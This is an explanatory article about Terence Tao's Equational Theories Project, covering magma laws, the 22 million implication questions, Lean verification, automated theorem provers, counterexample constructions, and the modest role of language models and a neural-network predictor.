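# Terence Tao's Equational Theories Project and how much AI contributed to it

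## The mathematical question and how the project was organised

The Equational Theories Project was an open online collaboration in algebra. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, launched it on 25 September 2024. Participants set out to determine which of 4,694 short algebraic laws follow from which others, a total of 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions. They finished on 14 April 2025, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) published the full account that December in *The Equational Theories Project*, a paper with 34 authors, including Tao.

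Tao meant the project as a pilot for a new way of doing research, in which many people and several kinds of software work on one problem. Stating the problem requires very little mathematics.

### Laws, implications and counterexamples

A magma is a set with one binary operation, written ◇, which combines any two elements x and y into an element x ◇ y of the same set. The operation need not obey any rule. The integers form one magma under addition and another under subtraction.

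An equational law is an equation in ◇ and variables that must hold for all values of the variables. The project gave every law a number. The commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, is E43, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, is E4512. Addition satisfies both laws, while subtraction satisfies neither. The singleton law, x = y, is E2. Only a magma with a single element can satisfy it, because it makes all elements equal. The order of a law is the number of times ◇ occurs in it, so E2 has order 0, E43 has order 2 and E4512 has order 4.

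Law A implies law B if every magma that obeys A also obeys B. For example, the law x = x ◇ y (E4) implies the law x = x ◇ x (E3), because E4 holds for every y, including y = x.

The converse is false, and a single counterexample proves it. Petracci, one of the participants, gives one in the master's thesis *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project*. It is a magma with two elements, 0 and 1, where x ◇ y is the larger of x and y. Any element combined with itself gives itself, so the magma obeys E3. But 0 ◇ 1 is 1, not 0, so the magma breaks E4. A proof that one law does not imply another is called a refutation.

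The implication graph has a point for each law and an arrow from A to B whenever A implies B. The project's main goal was to complete this graph for all laws of order at most 4. Participants later added a second version, the finite implication graph, which covers only finite magmas. Every implication that holds for all magmas also holds for finite ones, but some implications hold only for finite magmas because every counterexample is infinite.

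Petracci sets out in full the counting argument that gives the number of laws. A law of order 3, for example, has three operations and five places for variables. There are 14 ways to arrange the brackets and the equals sign, and 52 ways to decide which of the five places share a variable, so there are 14 × 52 = 728 ways to write such a law. Swapping the two sides does not change the law, so each law appears twice in this count, which leaves 364. Even orders need a small correction, partly because equations such as x ◇ y = x ◇ y hold in every magma and so repeat the trivial law x = x. The totals for orders 0 to 4 are 2, 5, 39, 364 and 4,284, which add up to 4,694. Asking whether each law implies each of the 4,693 others gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

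### Why no single procedure answers every question

A computer can approach any of these questions in two ways. If A implies B, a theorem of the algebraist Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that some finite chain of substitutions, each using only A, turns the left side of B into the right side. A program that tries all chains in order of length will eventually find it. If A does not imply B, a program can search the finite magmas one by one for a counterexample. If all the counterexamples are infinite, however, both searches run forever, and an observer cannot distinguish this case from one in which a proof exists but is very long.

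Implication between laws is undecidable in general, so no single program can give the right answer for every possible pair. This result covers laws of every length. It does not show that any particular question among the project's 22 million is unanswerable, but the participants had no guarantee at the start that they could answer them all.

Proving what a short law implies can also take a long argument. The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), E1689, has only four operations, and any magma that satisfies it has only one element. According to Bolan and colleagues, computers produced every known proof of this, although the project's participants rewrote one so that a person could read it.

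### Where the question came from

On 16 July 2023 a user of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, asked whether any law lies strictly between the commutative law and the constant law x ◇ y = z ◇ w (E46). Such a law would follow from the constant law and imply the commutative law, with neither implication reversible. Another user soon proposed the law (x ◇ x) ◇ y = y ◇ x.

This law implies commutativity, though the proof takes some manipulation. Let s = x ◇ x. Setting y = x in the law gives s ◇ x = s, and setting y = s gives s ◇ s = s ◇ x, so s ◇ s = s. Replacing x with s in the law then gives s ◇ y = y ◇ s, so squares commute with everything. But the original law also gives s ◇ y = y ◇ x, so y ◇ x = y ◇ s, which means we can replace the right-hand factor of any product with its square. Writing t for y ◇ y, we get y ◇ x = s ◇ y = s ◇ t = t ◇ s = t ◇ x = x ◇ y.

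A follow-up question on 17 July asked the same about the associative law, and Tao was among those who answered. Within days he asked on the social network Mastodon whether software could map such relations on a large scale. There he proposed the challenge that became the project, which was to take all laws with at most four operations and determine every implication between them. He first estimated that there were about a thousand such laws, then revised this to about five thousand. He imagined automation settling perhaps 90% of the implications and human experts working on the most interesting of the rest, but added that he had made the percentages up.

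Nobody volunteered. More than a year later, Tao had finished leading a group that formalised an existing paper proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about the additive structure of sets. Formalising a proof means writing it in Lean so that it passes the check. He wanted to know whether the same style of teamwork could produce new mathematics, and he went back to his old challenge.

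In the slides for a 15 September talk that shares the paper's title, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) list the features Tao wanted in a problem. It should break into many loosely connected pieces, each elementary and easy to check. It should suit both human and computer methods, and a solution to one piece should help with others. He also wanted a precise goal, so that even a small contribution made measurable progress, and something that would look good in a picture. The implication graph had all of these features, and it was too big for any one person or program.

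### What the pilot was meant to test

According to Petracci's summary of the launch post, Tao observed that mathematicians work in small groups who trust each other. They rarely collaborate with the public or with AI tools, because one undetected mistake can ruin the whole work. Proof assistants such as Lean address this problem by catching mistakes, whoever makes them. The pilot therefore aimed both to solve the algebra problem and to find out how to run an open project of this kind.

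The second goal seems to have mattered more to Tao. The day after the launch, he called the graph "sort of a MacGuffin", a pretext for finding other interesting mathematics and ways of working (Tao 2024, *Proposing a universal algebra exploration using Lean*). When a participant suggested a more abstract framework, he preferred to keep advanced terminology out of the front end so that someone with minimal training could contribute a small proof.

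Tao also hoped that the project would produce a benchmark for AI reasoning as a by-product. Two days after the launch, Tao (2024) wrote in *Thoughts and impressions thread* that if the project was left with, say, a thousand difficult implications, these could serve as one. The project itself did not produce a well-calibrated benchmark for theorem provers because, according to Bolan and colleagues, the participants lacked the expertise to build one to that field's standards.

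The project had two obvious precedents. The Polymath projects had used blogs and wikis to solve research problems in the open, but human moderators had to read and combine the contributions, which nobody could do for 22 million statements. The Busy Beaver Challenge of 2022–2024 was a closer precedent. Its volunteers analysed about 180 million simple theoretical computers, called five-state Turing machines, to find the most steps one can run before it stops. They verified the answer, 47,176,870, in the proof assistant Coq. Tao built his project around formal proof from the beginning, whereas the Busy Beaver volunteers turned to it only late in theirs.

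### Three kinds of software

People discussing the project can easily confuse three kinds of program. Lean is a proof assistant. A person or another program writes a statement and a proof, and Lean checks whether the proof is correct. It has some built-in routines that fill in small steps, but, as Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains, having a proof assistant does not mean that one can generate proofs automatically.

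An automated theorem prover, such as Vampire or Prover9, takes assumptions and a desired conclusion from the user and searches for a proof using fixed logical rules. The project's participants used these programs without any machine learning. In a later blog post, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, Tao calls them "good old fashioned AI", and how much credit AI deserves for the project depends a good deal on whether one accepts that label.

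A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on text. It can write a proof in English, a proof in Lean or a program that searches for counterexamples, and any of these may be wrong. When the project launched, Tao expected such tools to contribute, and its design allowed for them because Lean checks every proof the same way, no matter who or what wrote it.

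### What Lean checks and what it cannot

Trust in Lean depends mainly on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the permitted axioms and results already in the library. Errors in the kernel are possible but rare. As extra precautions, the project checked the proofs with two other programs, allowed only a small set of axioms, and banned a shortcut that relies on less thoroughly tested parts of Lean. Bolan and colleagues mention AI tools as one possible source of proofs that exploit a loophole.

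Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. If someone had misplaced a bracket in the definition of E4512, Lean would have accepted correct proofs about the wrong law, and only a human reader could have caught the mistake.

The project also used a good deal of software around Lean that Lean did not check. The Lean files contain proofs of 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations. Outside programs derive all the other answers from these, for instance by the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Such programs can have bugs, and so can the ones that report progress. About a week in, a reporting error briefly led the participants to believe that they had proved or conjectured answers to 99.958% of the questions, when the real figure was about 95%.

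### From a forum post to an accepted proof

Work usually began with a conversation on Zulip, the chat forum for Lean users. At first Tao kept the list of open tasks himself in a forum thread, which he soon found "extraordinarily time-consuming". By the third day the organisers had moved the tasks to GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes.

From then on, each task followed a set route. After discussion on Zulip, an organiser posted the task on GitHub. A contributor claimed it by writing a comment, and a script prevented anyone else from claiming it at the same time. The contributor did the work and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's shared files. Automatic checks then compiled the project with the new material and ran the extra checking programs. A maintainer, one of the few people responsible for the shared files, reviewed the proposal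 and merged it into the main version if there were no problems. After a week, Tao protected the main version against direct changes, so that he too had to follow this route, and said this would presumably stop him from breaking it.

People who did not know Lean could write an ordinary proof in the blueprint, a readable document that accompanied the code, and leave others to formalise it. Formalising could also reveal mistakes, as when Petracci and two colleagues found errors in the written version of one difficult refutation while putting it into Lean.

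In a traditional collaboration, usually fewer than ten mathematicians read and correct one another's drafts. This project had more than fifty people in different time zones, some without graduate training in mathematics, and they could not have checked each other's work that way. Because Lean checked the proofs, a reviewer could accept a stranger's proof without following the argument, and could spend the time on the definitions, the statement and the surrounding code. Other contributors could then build on the result without knowing anything about who had supplied it.

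The burden fell on the maintainers instead. There were three at first and later four, and one of them, Shreyas Srinivas, concluded that maintenance was a full-time job. In October 2024 Tao suggested that the project was close to the largest that volunteers could run. He withdrew the claim after Mario Carneiro, another participant, pointed to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which is arguably larger and has relied mostly on volunteers for years. But Mathlib had years to train its reviewers, and Bolan and colleagues think that their own small team let some poor design choices through. Contributors once built a theory of free magmas from scratch, then discovered that Mathlib already had one.

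## How the 22 million implications were settled

There are 22,033,636 ordered pairs of laws, including the 4,694 trivial cases in which a law implies itself. According to Bolan and colleagues, 8,178,279 of the pairs (37.12%) are implications and 13,855,357 (62.88%) are not. By 16 October 2024, three weeks after the launch, only 362 pairs were still unresolved, but the hardest of those took months.

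### Deriving most answers from a few

The method that takes the least work is to deduce new answers from old ones. Implication is transitive, so if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Transitivity also gives new refutations. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, because otherwise A would too.

Each answer also settles a mirror-image question, because reversing every product in a proof gives a proof about the reversed laws. For example, reversing the law x = x ◇ y (E4) gives x = y ◇ x (E5). E4 implies x = x ◇ (y ◇ y) (E11), so E5 implies x = (y ◇ y) ◇ x.

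Because of these two rules, it was enough to prove 10,657 implications in Lean (0.13% of the true ones) and refute 586,925 (about 4% of the false ones).

A program that only substituted one law into another proved about 15,000 implications, and about four million more followed from these by transitivity. If x stands alone on the left of a law and does not appear on the right, then the right side has the same value whatever x is, so all elements are equal. Such a law is equivalent to the singleton law, E2. In total, 1,496 of the 4,694 laws are equivalent to E2, though not all of them are this easy to recognize. The full list falls into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws.

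### Searching all the small magmas

A finite magma is a multiplication table, and a computer can test it against all 4,694 laws. If a table satisfies 1,000 of them and fails the other 3,694, it refutes 1,000 × 3,694 implications, or nearly 3.7 million. Participants tested all roughly 4.3 billion tables with two, three or four elements. This took 165 CPU-hours and refuted 13,632,566 implications. A set of 524 of these tables was enough to refute them all.

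These refutations cover 98.4% of the false implications according to the paper's own totals, though the paper states 96.3%. The lower percentage matches its count for magmas of size 3, which is 13,345,053, so someone may have used that count instead of the total. The paper then attributes a further 415,293 refutations to size 4, which would bring the sum above the stated total, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. The total agrees with another percentage in the paper, 61.9% of all implications, so 98.4% is the safer figure. That leaves about 223,000 false implications for other methods.

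The same search was infeasible at size 5, where there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables. Random sampling did not help much because a random table tends to obey very few laws, so participants had to look for larger magmas with some structure.

### Linear magmas, and a worked refutation

Linear magmas were the most productive structure and one of the simplest. Their elements are numbers, or things that can be added and multiplied like numbers, and x ◇ y = ax + by for fixed a and b. Any expression in ◇ then becomes a sum of multiples of its variables, so checking a law only requires comparing coefficients. In practice, participants worked with remainders modulo a prime p and had a program try many choices of p, a and b.

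Consider the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) (E1286). Apart from the one-element magma, the smallest magma that obeys it has seven elements, so no table of size 2 to 4 can show what it fails to imply. But the operation x ◇ y = x + 7y modulo 11 obeys it. Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives

- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = (x + 7y) + 7x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = (8x + 7y) + 7y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y
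- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = y + 56x + 21y = 56x + 22y = x

The last step holds because 56 has remainder 1 and 22 has remainder 0 when divided by 11. But x ◇ x = 8x, so 1 ◇ 1 = 8, and the magma does not satisfy x = x ◇ x (E3). Therefore E1286 does not imply E3.

Some refutations need an infinite magma. For example, on the integers, let x ◇ y be 2x minus y/2, with y/2 rounded down. This operation satisfies x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z) (E1117) but not x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x (E2441), because the right side of E2441 is 0 when x = 1.

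No finite magma satisfies E1117 but not E2441. Under E1117, if we start from x, multiply by z on the right, then by y on the left, and do both again, we return to x. On a finite set this makes each of these multiplications reversible, so we can also start with the left multiplication and still return to x. Setting all the variables equal then gives E2441. Participants used arguments of this kind to prove 820 implications that hold for finite magmas but not in general. They obtained about 200 of these by giving a prover the fact that a function from a finite set to itself reaches every element exactly when it never repeats a value. They could not settle whether E677 implies E255 for finite magmas, or the mirror-image question.

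### How a theorem prover finds a proof

Automated theorem provers were the main tools for proving the true implications. A prover such as Vampire starts with the assumptions and the negation of the desired conclusion, then combines these statements to derive new ones until it reaches a contradiction. Its main rule is called superposition. When one side of an equation matches part of another statement, the prover replaces that part with the other side of the equation.

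Vampire's proof that x = y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x)) (E999) implies x = y ◇ (z ◇ (y ◇ x)) (E86) is short enough to follow by hand. Under E999, any element x equals y times something, so every element is a product. The product z ◇ w can therefore be any element u, and the law becomes x = y ◇ (u ◇ (y ◇ x)), which is E86 with u in place of z.

Vampire does the same thing mechanically. It assumes that E86 fails, so there are elements a, b and c with a ≠ b ◇ (c ◇ (b ◇ a)). It then superposes E999 on itself, replacing z ◇ w with a single variable, and gets y ◇ (u ◇ (y ◇ x)) = x. This equation reduces the right side of the inequality to a, which leaves a ≠ a.

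Most derivations are less direct than this, and a prover can generate too many useless consequences. Users control this with settings. Prover9, for example, gives each statement a weight based on its length and discards any above a limit. It can prove every true implication in the project if the limit is suitable. With its default settings, it needs at most a second per law to prove everything that law implies, except for two laws and their mirror images, which take somewhat longer. Participants learned much of this only in hindsight, and some had never used a prover before.

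### Rebuilding the proof in Lean

Provers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, so the project did not accept their answers unchecked. Many provers can output a list of the steps they took. Participants wrote Lean counterparts of Vampire's main rules and a script that turned Vampire's list into a Lean file applying those rules in the same order. The file for E999 and E86 contains the law, the negated conclusion, the derived equation and the contradiction, much as described above. If Vampire had made an invalid step, Lean would have rejected the file.

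Participants also built MagmaEgg, a prover for magmas. It outputs a chain of substitutions leading from one side of the desired law to the other, and Lean can check the chain using only the basic properties of equality.

Calling the provers from inside Lean would have been more elegant, and some participants did this in their own copies of the project. But one such tool at first required every user to install extra software. The scripts were quicker to write and required nothing from other contributors.

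### Helping a program find a counterexample

Other programs search for counterexamples. Mace4, the companion of Prover9, looks for a finite magma that satisfies one law but not another. Its success depends heavily on the user's input.

One question was whether x = (y ◇ y) ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x)) (E1518) implies x = x ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ x)) (E47). Given only these two laws, Mace4 had not ruled out counterexamples of size 11 after seven hours. Under E1518, multiplying on the left by a square, y ◇ y, reaches every element, so in a finite magma it sends different elements to different results. Adding this fact cut the search to under five minutes, and adding another consequence of E1518, (x ◇ x) ◇ x = x ◇ x, cut it to under one second.

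The search slowed down when participants added another true statement about left multiplication. The smallest counterexample has 15 elements, but the participants did not have these techniques at the time and used theory to construct one with 232.

The law x = x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ (x ◇ z)) (E854) required more back-and-forth between people and programs. In the forum thread *854*, Tao (2024) listed five open implications from it. A known magma with 12 elements had already refuted three others, and he noticed that deleting one element left a magma of 11 elements that still obeyed E854. He suggested adding elements to these magmas and using a prover to fill in the new entries.

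Another participant, Douglas McNeil, replied that he had already tried something similar, growing the 12-element magma to about 22 elements and also randomly changing its entries. Every magma that still obeyed E854 also obeyed the five target laws. Tao then found a likely reason. All five laws follow from x = x ◇ (y ◇ x) (E10), and although E854 does not imply E10, it forces E10 to hold for almost every pair of elements, with only one exception in the 12-element magma.

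Participants therefore used Vampire and another solver, Kissat, to build magmas with more exceptions to E10. They repeatedly erased random entries from the magmas' operation tables and had the solvers refill them. This eventually produced finite counterexamples to all five implications.

### Constructions that needed an idea

Sometimes the best approach was to choose a kind of magma in which the laws are easy to read. For integers x and y, let x ◇ y be the number one step from x, away from y, with x ◇ x = x. This operation satisfies x = (x ◇ y) ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ y) (E1648). If x and y differ, the first bracket is one step from x and the second is two steps from x in the same direction, so combining them takes one step back to x. The operation violates x = (x ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ y (E206) at x = 0 and y = −1, where the right side is −1.

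A less obvious trick refutes the implication from x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)) (E1485) to x = (x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x) (E151). The NAND operation on bits, 1 − xy, obeys both laws, so it can't refute the implication by itself. The trick is to make each element a circle of five bits, and to define the bit of x ◇ y at position i as 1 minus the product of x's next bit and y's previous bit. At each position, the right side of E1485 then uses the bit of y two places ahead and the bit of y three places back, which are the same bit on a circle of five. Both copies of x contribute the bit at the original position, so the law still holds. In E151 the shifts no longer match. If x = 10000, then x ◇ x = 11111, and squaring again gives 00000, which is not x. Bolan and colleagues found no easy way to refute this implication by their other methods.

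### Building an infinite magma one entry at a time

A greedy construction, which fills in an infinite multiplication table step by step, produced many of the refutations that simpler methods could not. Bolan and colleagues illustrate it by showing that x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)) (E73) does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x (E4380).

The construction starts with a table that is blank except for a few entries that break E4380. Four are enough here: 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 0 ◇ 2 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 3. At x = 0, the left side of E4380 is 0 ◇ 1 = 2 and the right side is 1 ◇ 0 = 3.

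Next, pick a blank entry, say 0 ◇ 3, and give it a value that has not appeared before, say 4. This has a consequence. Since 1 ◇ 0 = 3, setting x = 1 and y = 0 in E73 gives 1 = 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 3) = 0 ◇ 4, so we must also fill in 0 ◇ 4 = 1. The table now looks like this, with all other rows blank:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **1** | 3 | | | | |

We then move on to another blank entry and repeat. If we take the blanks in an order that eventually reaches each of them, we get a complete infinite table. It obeys E73 but still breaks E4380, because the first four entries never change.

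A new entry might have to take two values at once. If 1 ◇ 0 and 2 ◇ 0 had both been 3, E73 would have required 0 ◇ 4 to equal both 1 and 2. To prevent this, we add a rule that no value may occur twice in a column. Another rule, that x ◇ y never equals y, avoids some awkward special cases. We then have to prove that filling in a blank never breaks any of the rules.

Finding the right rules usually takes trial and error. *Infinite magma constructions*, a chapter of the project's blueprint, works through this for x = y ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x)) (E65). The obvious extension can assign two values to the same entry of the operation table. Requiring x ◇ x = y whenever y ◇ x = y prevents this. The rule follows from E65, so adding it excludes no magma that satisfies E65. Programs could find many rules of this kind automatically.

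Other rules do not follow from the law, so participants had to guess them. They could not fully automate the guessing, but they could test each guess with a prover. If the law and the proposed rule together implied the target, the rule made a counterexample impossible, so they dropped it. If the prover found no such proof after a long search, the rule was probably safe, though a longer search might have found one.

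### The hardest refutation

About two dozen refutations needed delicate, custom constructions. The hardest was showing that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) (E1729) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)) (E817). E1729 was the last law whose implications the project settled.

Squares play a special part in E1729, so the participants built them first. They chose a smaller magma as the set of all squares, then added new elements and chose the square of each. Next they filled in the products of a square with a new element, and finally the products of two new elements. Versions of the greedy construction helped at several stages, but the choices made at each stage had to keep the next one possible.

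Finding and formalising the proof took several months. The written proof and the Lean version went through several rounds of revision together. The final Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines from multiple contributors.

### Mistakes and safeguards

A prover can reason correctly from a premise its user did not mean to write. Suppose a user wants to tell Prover9 that a magma is finite. One way is to say that right multiplication never repeats a value if and only if it reaches every element. In symbols, the first half is "for all x, y and z, if y ◇ x = z ◇ x then y = z", and the second half is "for all u and v, there is some w with w ◇ u = v".

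If the user leaves out the words "for all", Prover9 puts them in front of the whole statement, so the two halves must be both true or both false for each choice of x, y, z, u and v. When y = z, the first half is trivially true, so the second half must be true for every u and v. The user has accidentally assumed that right multiplication always reaches every element.

Bolan and colleagues admit that mistakes of this kind gave them false proofs of the one implication for finite magmas that they leave open, from E677 to E255. Petracci shows that a finite magma obeying E677 also obeys E255 if, for every x, the equation w ◇ x = x has a solution w. The accidental assumption immediately supplies that solution. Each of the prover's steps does follow from the premises, so checking them would not expose the error. Formalising the argument in Lean would expose it, because the user must also prove the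 premise about finite magmas.

Human proofs had gaps too, particularly in greedy constructions, which require checking many special cases. Provers and Lean often found cases that the author had missed, and some of these forced major changes to the construction's rules. Petracci and two colleagues, for example, found errors in the refutation of the implication from x = (y ◇ y) ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)) (E1516) to x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x (E255). Another participant had formalised the first part by adapting his code for a related refutation, but the three had to repair the written argument before they could formalise the rest. The formalisation came to about 2,000 lines and took about a month of continuous work.

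The project also had to consider false proofs that Lean might wrongly accept. Lean's programming language lets a program add results to the list of established facts without checking them first, so a careless or adversarial program could make a false theorem look proved. One of the extra checking programs, lean4checker, guards against this by putting every result through the kernel again from scratch. The other, lean4lean, is a separately written checker, so it could also catch a bug in the kernel. Bolan and colleagues believe that theirs was the first project to use it this way. The banned shortcut, native_decide, accepts the result of running a compiled program, so it relies on Lean's compiler.

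## What theorem provers, language models and neural networks contributed

When the project began, participants hoped that large language models would write many of the proofs. On 29 September 2024, four days after the launch, Tao expected AI tools to be ready by the time the project could accept very large contributions. On 1 October, when about three million implications were still open, he expected AI-assisted results "soon".

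By 5 October participants had formalised the implications proved in a run of the theorem prover Vampire, and 99.866% of the questions had answers. Tao thought that AI might still help with the ten thousand or so hard questions he expected to remain, but a week later he called its contribution so far peripheral. Shreyas Srinivas, one of the maintainers, wrote on 16 October that nobody had expected provers to dominate the project.

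Bolan and colleagues conclude that theorem provers were significantly more effective at generating proofs than the language models available to the public. The participants largely stopped using language models, except to write code for the tools that display the implication graph.

### What language models did

Besides that code, Bolan and colleagues credit language models with some autocompletion in Lean. GitHub Copilot, which suggests how to continue a piece of code, filled in routine lines while people formalised proofs. Tao also used it to translate Lean statements into ordinary mathematical text. He pasted in the Lean version and started typing the readable one, and Copilot usually finished it the way he wanted. He thought this worked well because the project's statements were so standardised.

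The only mathematical contribution they mention is ChatGPT's guess about the law x ◇ y = x ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ z) (E3523). Write t for (y ◇ y) ◇ z. The law lets us replace t with y whenever t is the right-hand factor of a product, so t ◇ t = t ◇ y. Applying the law to t itself gives x ◇ t = x ◇ ((t ◇ t) ◇ w), and therefore x ◇ y = x ◇ ((t ◇ y) ◇ w). We can now also replace the longer expression (t ◇ y) ◇ w with y in the same position, and repeating the argument gives longer and longer expressions without end.

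A complete rewriting system for a law is a set of simplifying rules that brings two expressions to the same form exactly when the law makes them equal. With such a system for E3523, we can decide whether E3523 implies another law by simplifying both sides of that law and comparing the results. For example, E3523 does not imply the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, because no rule simplifies either side and the two sides are different.

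E3523 produces infinitely many rules, so somebody had to find the general pattern. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, guessed it from a few examples. Participants could then verify the guess formally, which settled every implication from E3523. Taucher (2024), in *For `AI-assisted contributions`*, gave the same prompt to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, and got a similar answer after 57 seconds.

Bolan and colleagues report that, on most of the hard implications, language models suggested nothing useful that the participants could not already propose themselves. It is less clear how hard the participants tried to use them. On 13 October, Tao (2024) asked for ideas in *How could machine learning/AI be deployed on this project?* and suggested getting access to more advanced models and testing Lean assistants such as LeanCopilot. The participant Michael Bucko was already using LeanCopilot, Anthropic's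 Claude inside a code editor, and o1 in a browser. Someone else asked whether anyone had tried DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a public model that writes Lean proofs, and Pietro Monticone, one of the maintainers, did not think so.

There were other small experiments. *Intuition machine*, a participant's blog post, lists LeanDojo, a toolkit for applying machine learning to Lean, among the many things the author tried. In *ChatGPT knows that Terrence is a prominent mathematician*, Taucher (2024) had ChatGPT summarise the forum discussion of E854. But nobody compared provers and language models on the same questions under the same conditions.

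### Why provers did so much more

In *Employing the newest AI tools*, Brox (2025) quotes a December 2025 blog post in which Tao explains that modern AI tools played no major role because theorem provers were far cheaper to run and had already handled the vast majority of the implications that the AI tools could resolve. Tao adds that the project was largely complete before the most advanced models came out.

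The point about cost is plausible for true implications. Prover9 could go through nearly all 4,694 laws in under 80 minutes, at a second or less per law. If a language model took 57 seconds per question, as o1-preview did on Taucher's prompt, it would need a week to answer 10,657 questions one after another, and someone would still have to check the answers. This comparison is rough because nobody published a cost per implication for language models. The Prover9 figure also benefits from hindsight, since some proofs at first took minutes or even hours to find during the project.

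The Vampire run on 5 October, ten days after the launch, added the last proofs needed to establish every true implication, which left none for a language model to prove. This can be confirmed from the counts Tao gave on 14 October. The implications that participants had proved directly and those that followed from them add up to 8,178,279, which is also the final total.

On the hardest refutations, however, the problem was the quality of the ideas that language models of the time produced, rather than cost or overlap. Provers could not settle these refutations on their own, and some stayed open for weeks, so there was both time and reason to use a language model.

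Tao had already seen this limitation in o1, then OpenAI's newest model. Ten days before the launch, Willison (2024) quoted his opinion that o1 could reach a correct solution with many hints but did not come up with the key ideas. Tao compared working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, later quoted him as saying that AI "really started being useful for many different tasks" in 2025. By late November 2024, participants had at least a claimed proof for every implication. Better models came too late to help find those proofs, though they might have helped with the formalisation, which went on until April 2025.

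So the paper's conclusions about AI apply mainly to public models from late 2024. Tao drafted the conclusions in April 2025, called them "very much a tentative draft" and asked the other participants for corrections (Tao 2025, *Writing the paper*). The published version still covers only publicly available models, which excludes systems such as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for finding proofs in Lean, which one participant had wished for in October.

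### How the answer depends on the measure

Roughly speaking, a little under a fifth of the project's questions were left for theorem provers to settle. That is far less than Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who followed the project, suggested when he asked half-jokingly in Tao's thread whether provers hadn't already done over 99% of the work. The search through small multiplication tables, which used no prover, settled 61.9% of the questions. True implications make up another 37.1%, and a simple substitution program, together with transitivity, settled about half of those, leaving roughly the other half for the provers. The last 1% of the questions are false implications that the small tables could not refute, and they include all the difficult refutations.

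ChatGPT's guess contributed very little by this measure. At most 9,386 questions, or 0.04% of the total, start from E3523 or its mirror image, and other methods had probably settled some of these already.

Counting questions also gives easy facts a lot of weight. Each of the 1,496 laws equivalent to the singleton law implies all 4,694 laws. These 7.0 million implications are 86% of all the true ones, and they all follow from knowing which laws force a magma to have only one element.

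If we go by difficulty instead, people deserve most of the credit. On 29 October 2024 only 20 implications were still open, and they all came from E854, E1323, E1485, E1516, E1729 and the mirror images of these laws. People devised the constructions that eventually refuted these implications, although they often used provers and other solvers to test a rule or fill in a table.

Computation, such as the 165 CPU-hours for the table search, was a small part of the work. People had to spend days building software that could turn huge amounts of prover output into Lean files, remove the redundant ones and compile the rest in a reasonable time. Language models may have saved some of this time by helping to write code, but nobody measured how much.

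The participants needed a theorem prover, though not a particular one. They could hardly have proved 10,657 implications by hand, and every known proof that E1689 forces a magma to have one element originally came from a computer. They would probably have completed the graph without any language model, because a person could have continued the pattern for E3523.

Prover9 can prove every true implication with suitable settings, and Bolan and colleagues report the same of Vampire 5.0, so either program could prove all the true implications alone if someone repeated the project today. In 2024, however, people proved the first few by hand, simple programs added millions more, and the Vampire run proved the rest.

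Bolan and colleagues suspect that some of the implications they settled early with provers had more interesting proofs that a person could have found and read. For E854, by contrast, the participants developed a sophisticated theory of the law before finite counterexamples made it unnecessary. They would not have developed the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

### A neural network that predicts the answers

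A different kind of AI did better at another task, predicting whether one law implies another. *Machine learning, first results* (Brox, 2024) describes a small convolutional neural network that Brox and Fernando Vaquerizo-Villar trained to do this. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors along its input. Here the input was the text of the two laws, character by character, with no proofs or multiplication tables, and the output was yes or no.

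The final version had five layers. Its makers trained it on 60% of the pairs, used another 20% to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 20%. It was right 99.7% of the time, or about 66,000 errors per 22 million questions. (The paper gives the error rate as 0.03% at one point, but it should be 0.3%.) Its makers then repeated the training with far fewer pairs.

| Share of pairs used for training | Approximate number of pairs | Accuracy |
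|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13 million | 99.7% |
| 5% | 1.1 million | 99.6% |
| 1% | 220,000 | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 110,000 | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 92.2% |

These figures look less surprising when compared with a simple rule that answers yes whenever the first law is equivalent to the singleton law, and no otherwise. By the project's totals, this rule would be right 94.8% of the time. That is better than the network trained on 0.1% of the pairs, although using the rule requires knowing which laws are equivalent to the singleton law. The network trained on 60% of the pairs still makes far fewer mistakes than the rule.

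It is unclear what the network learned. As a control, Brox and Vaquerizo-Villar retrained it with a random yes or no for every pair, and its accuracy fell to 49.99%, as expected from chance. This helps to rule out a fault in the test, but it does not show whether the network had learned anything about the laws themselves. The real answers are transitive, unlike random ones, and a network might use such regularities without finding any meaningful pattern in the equations.

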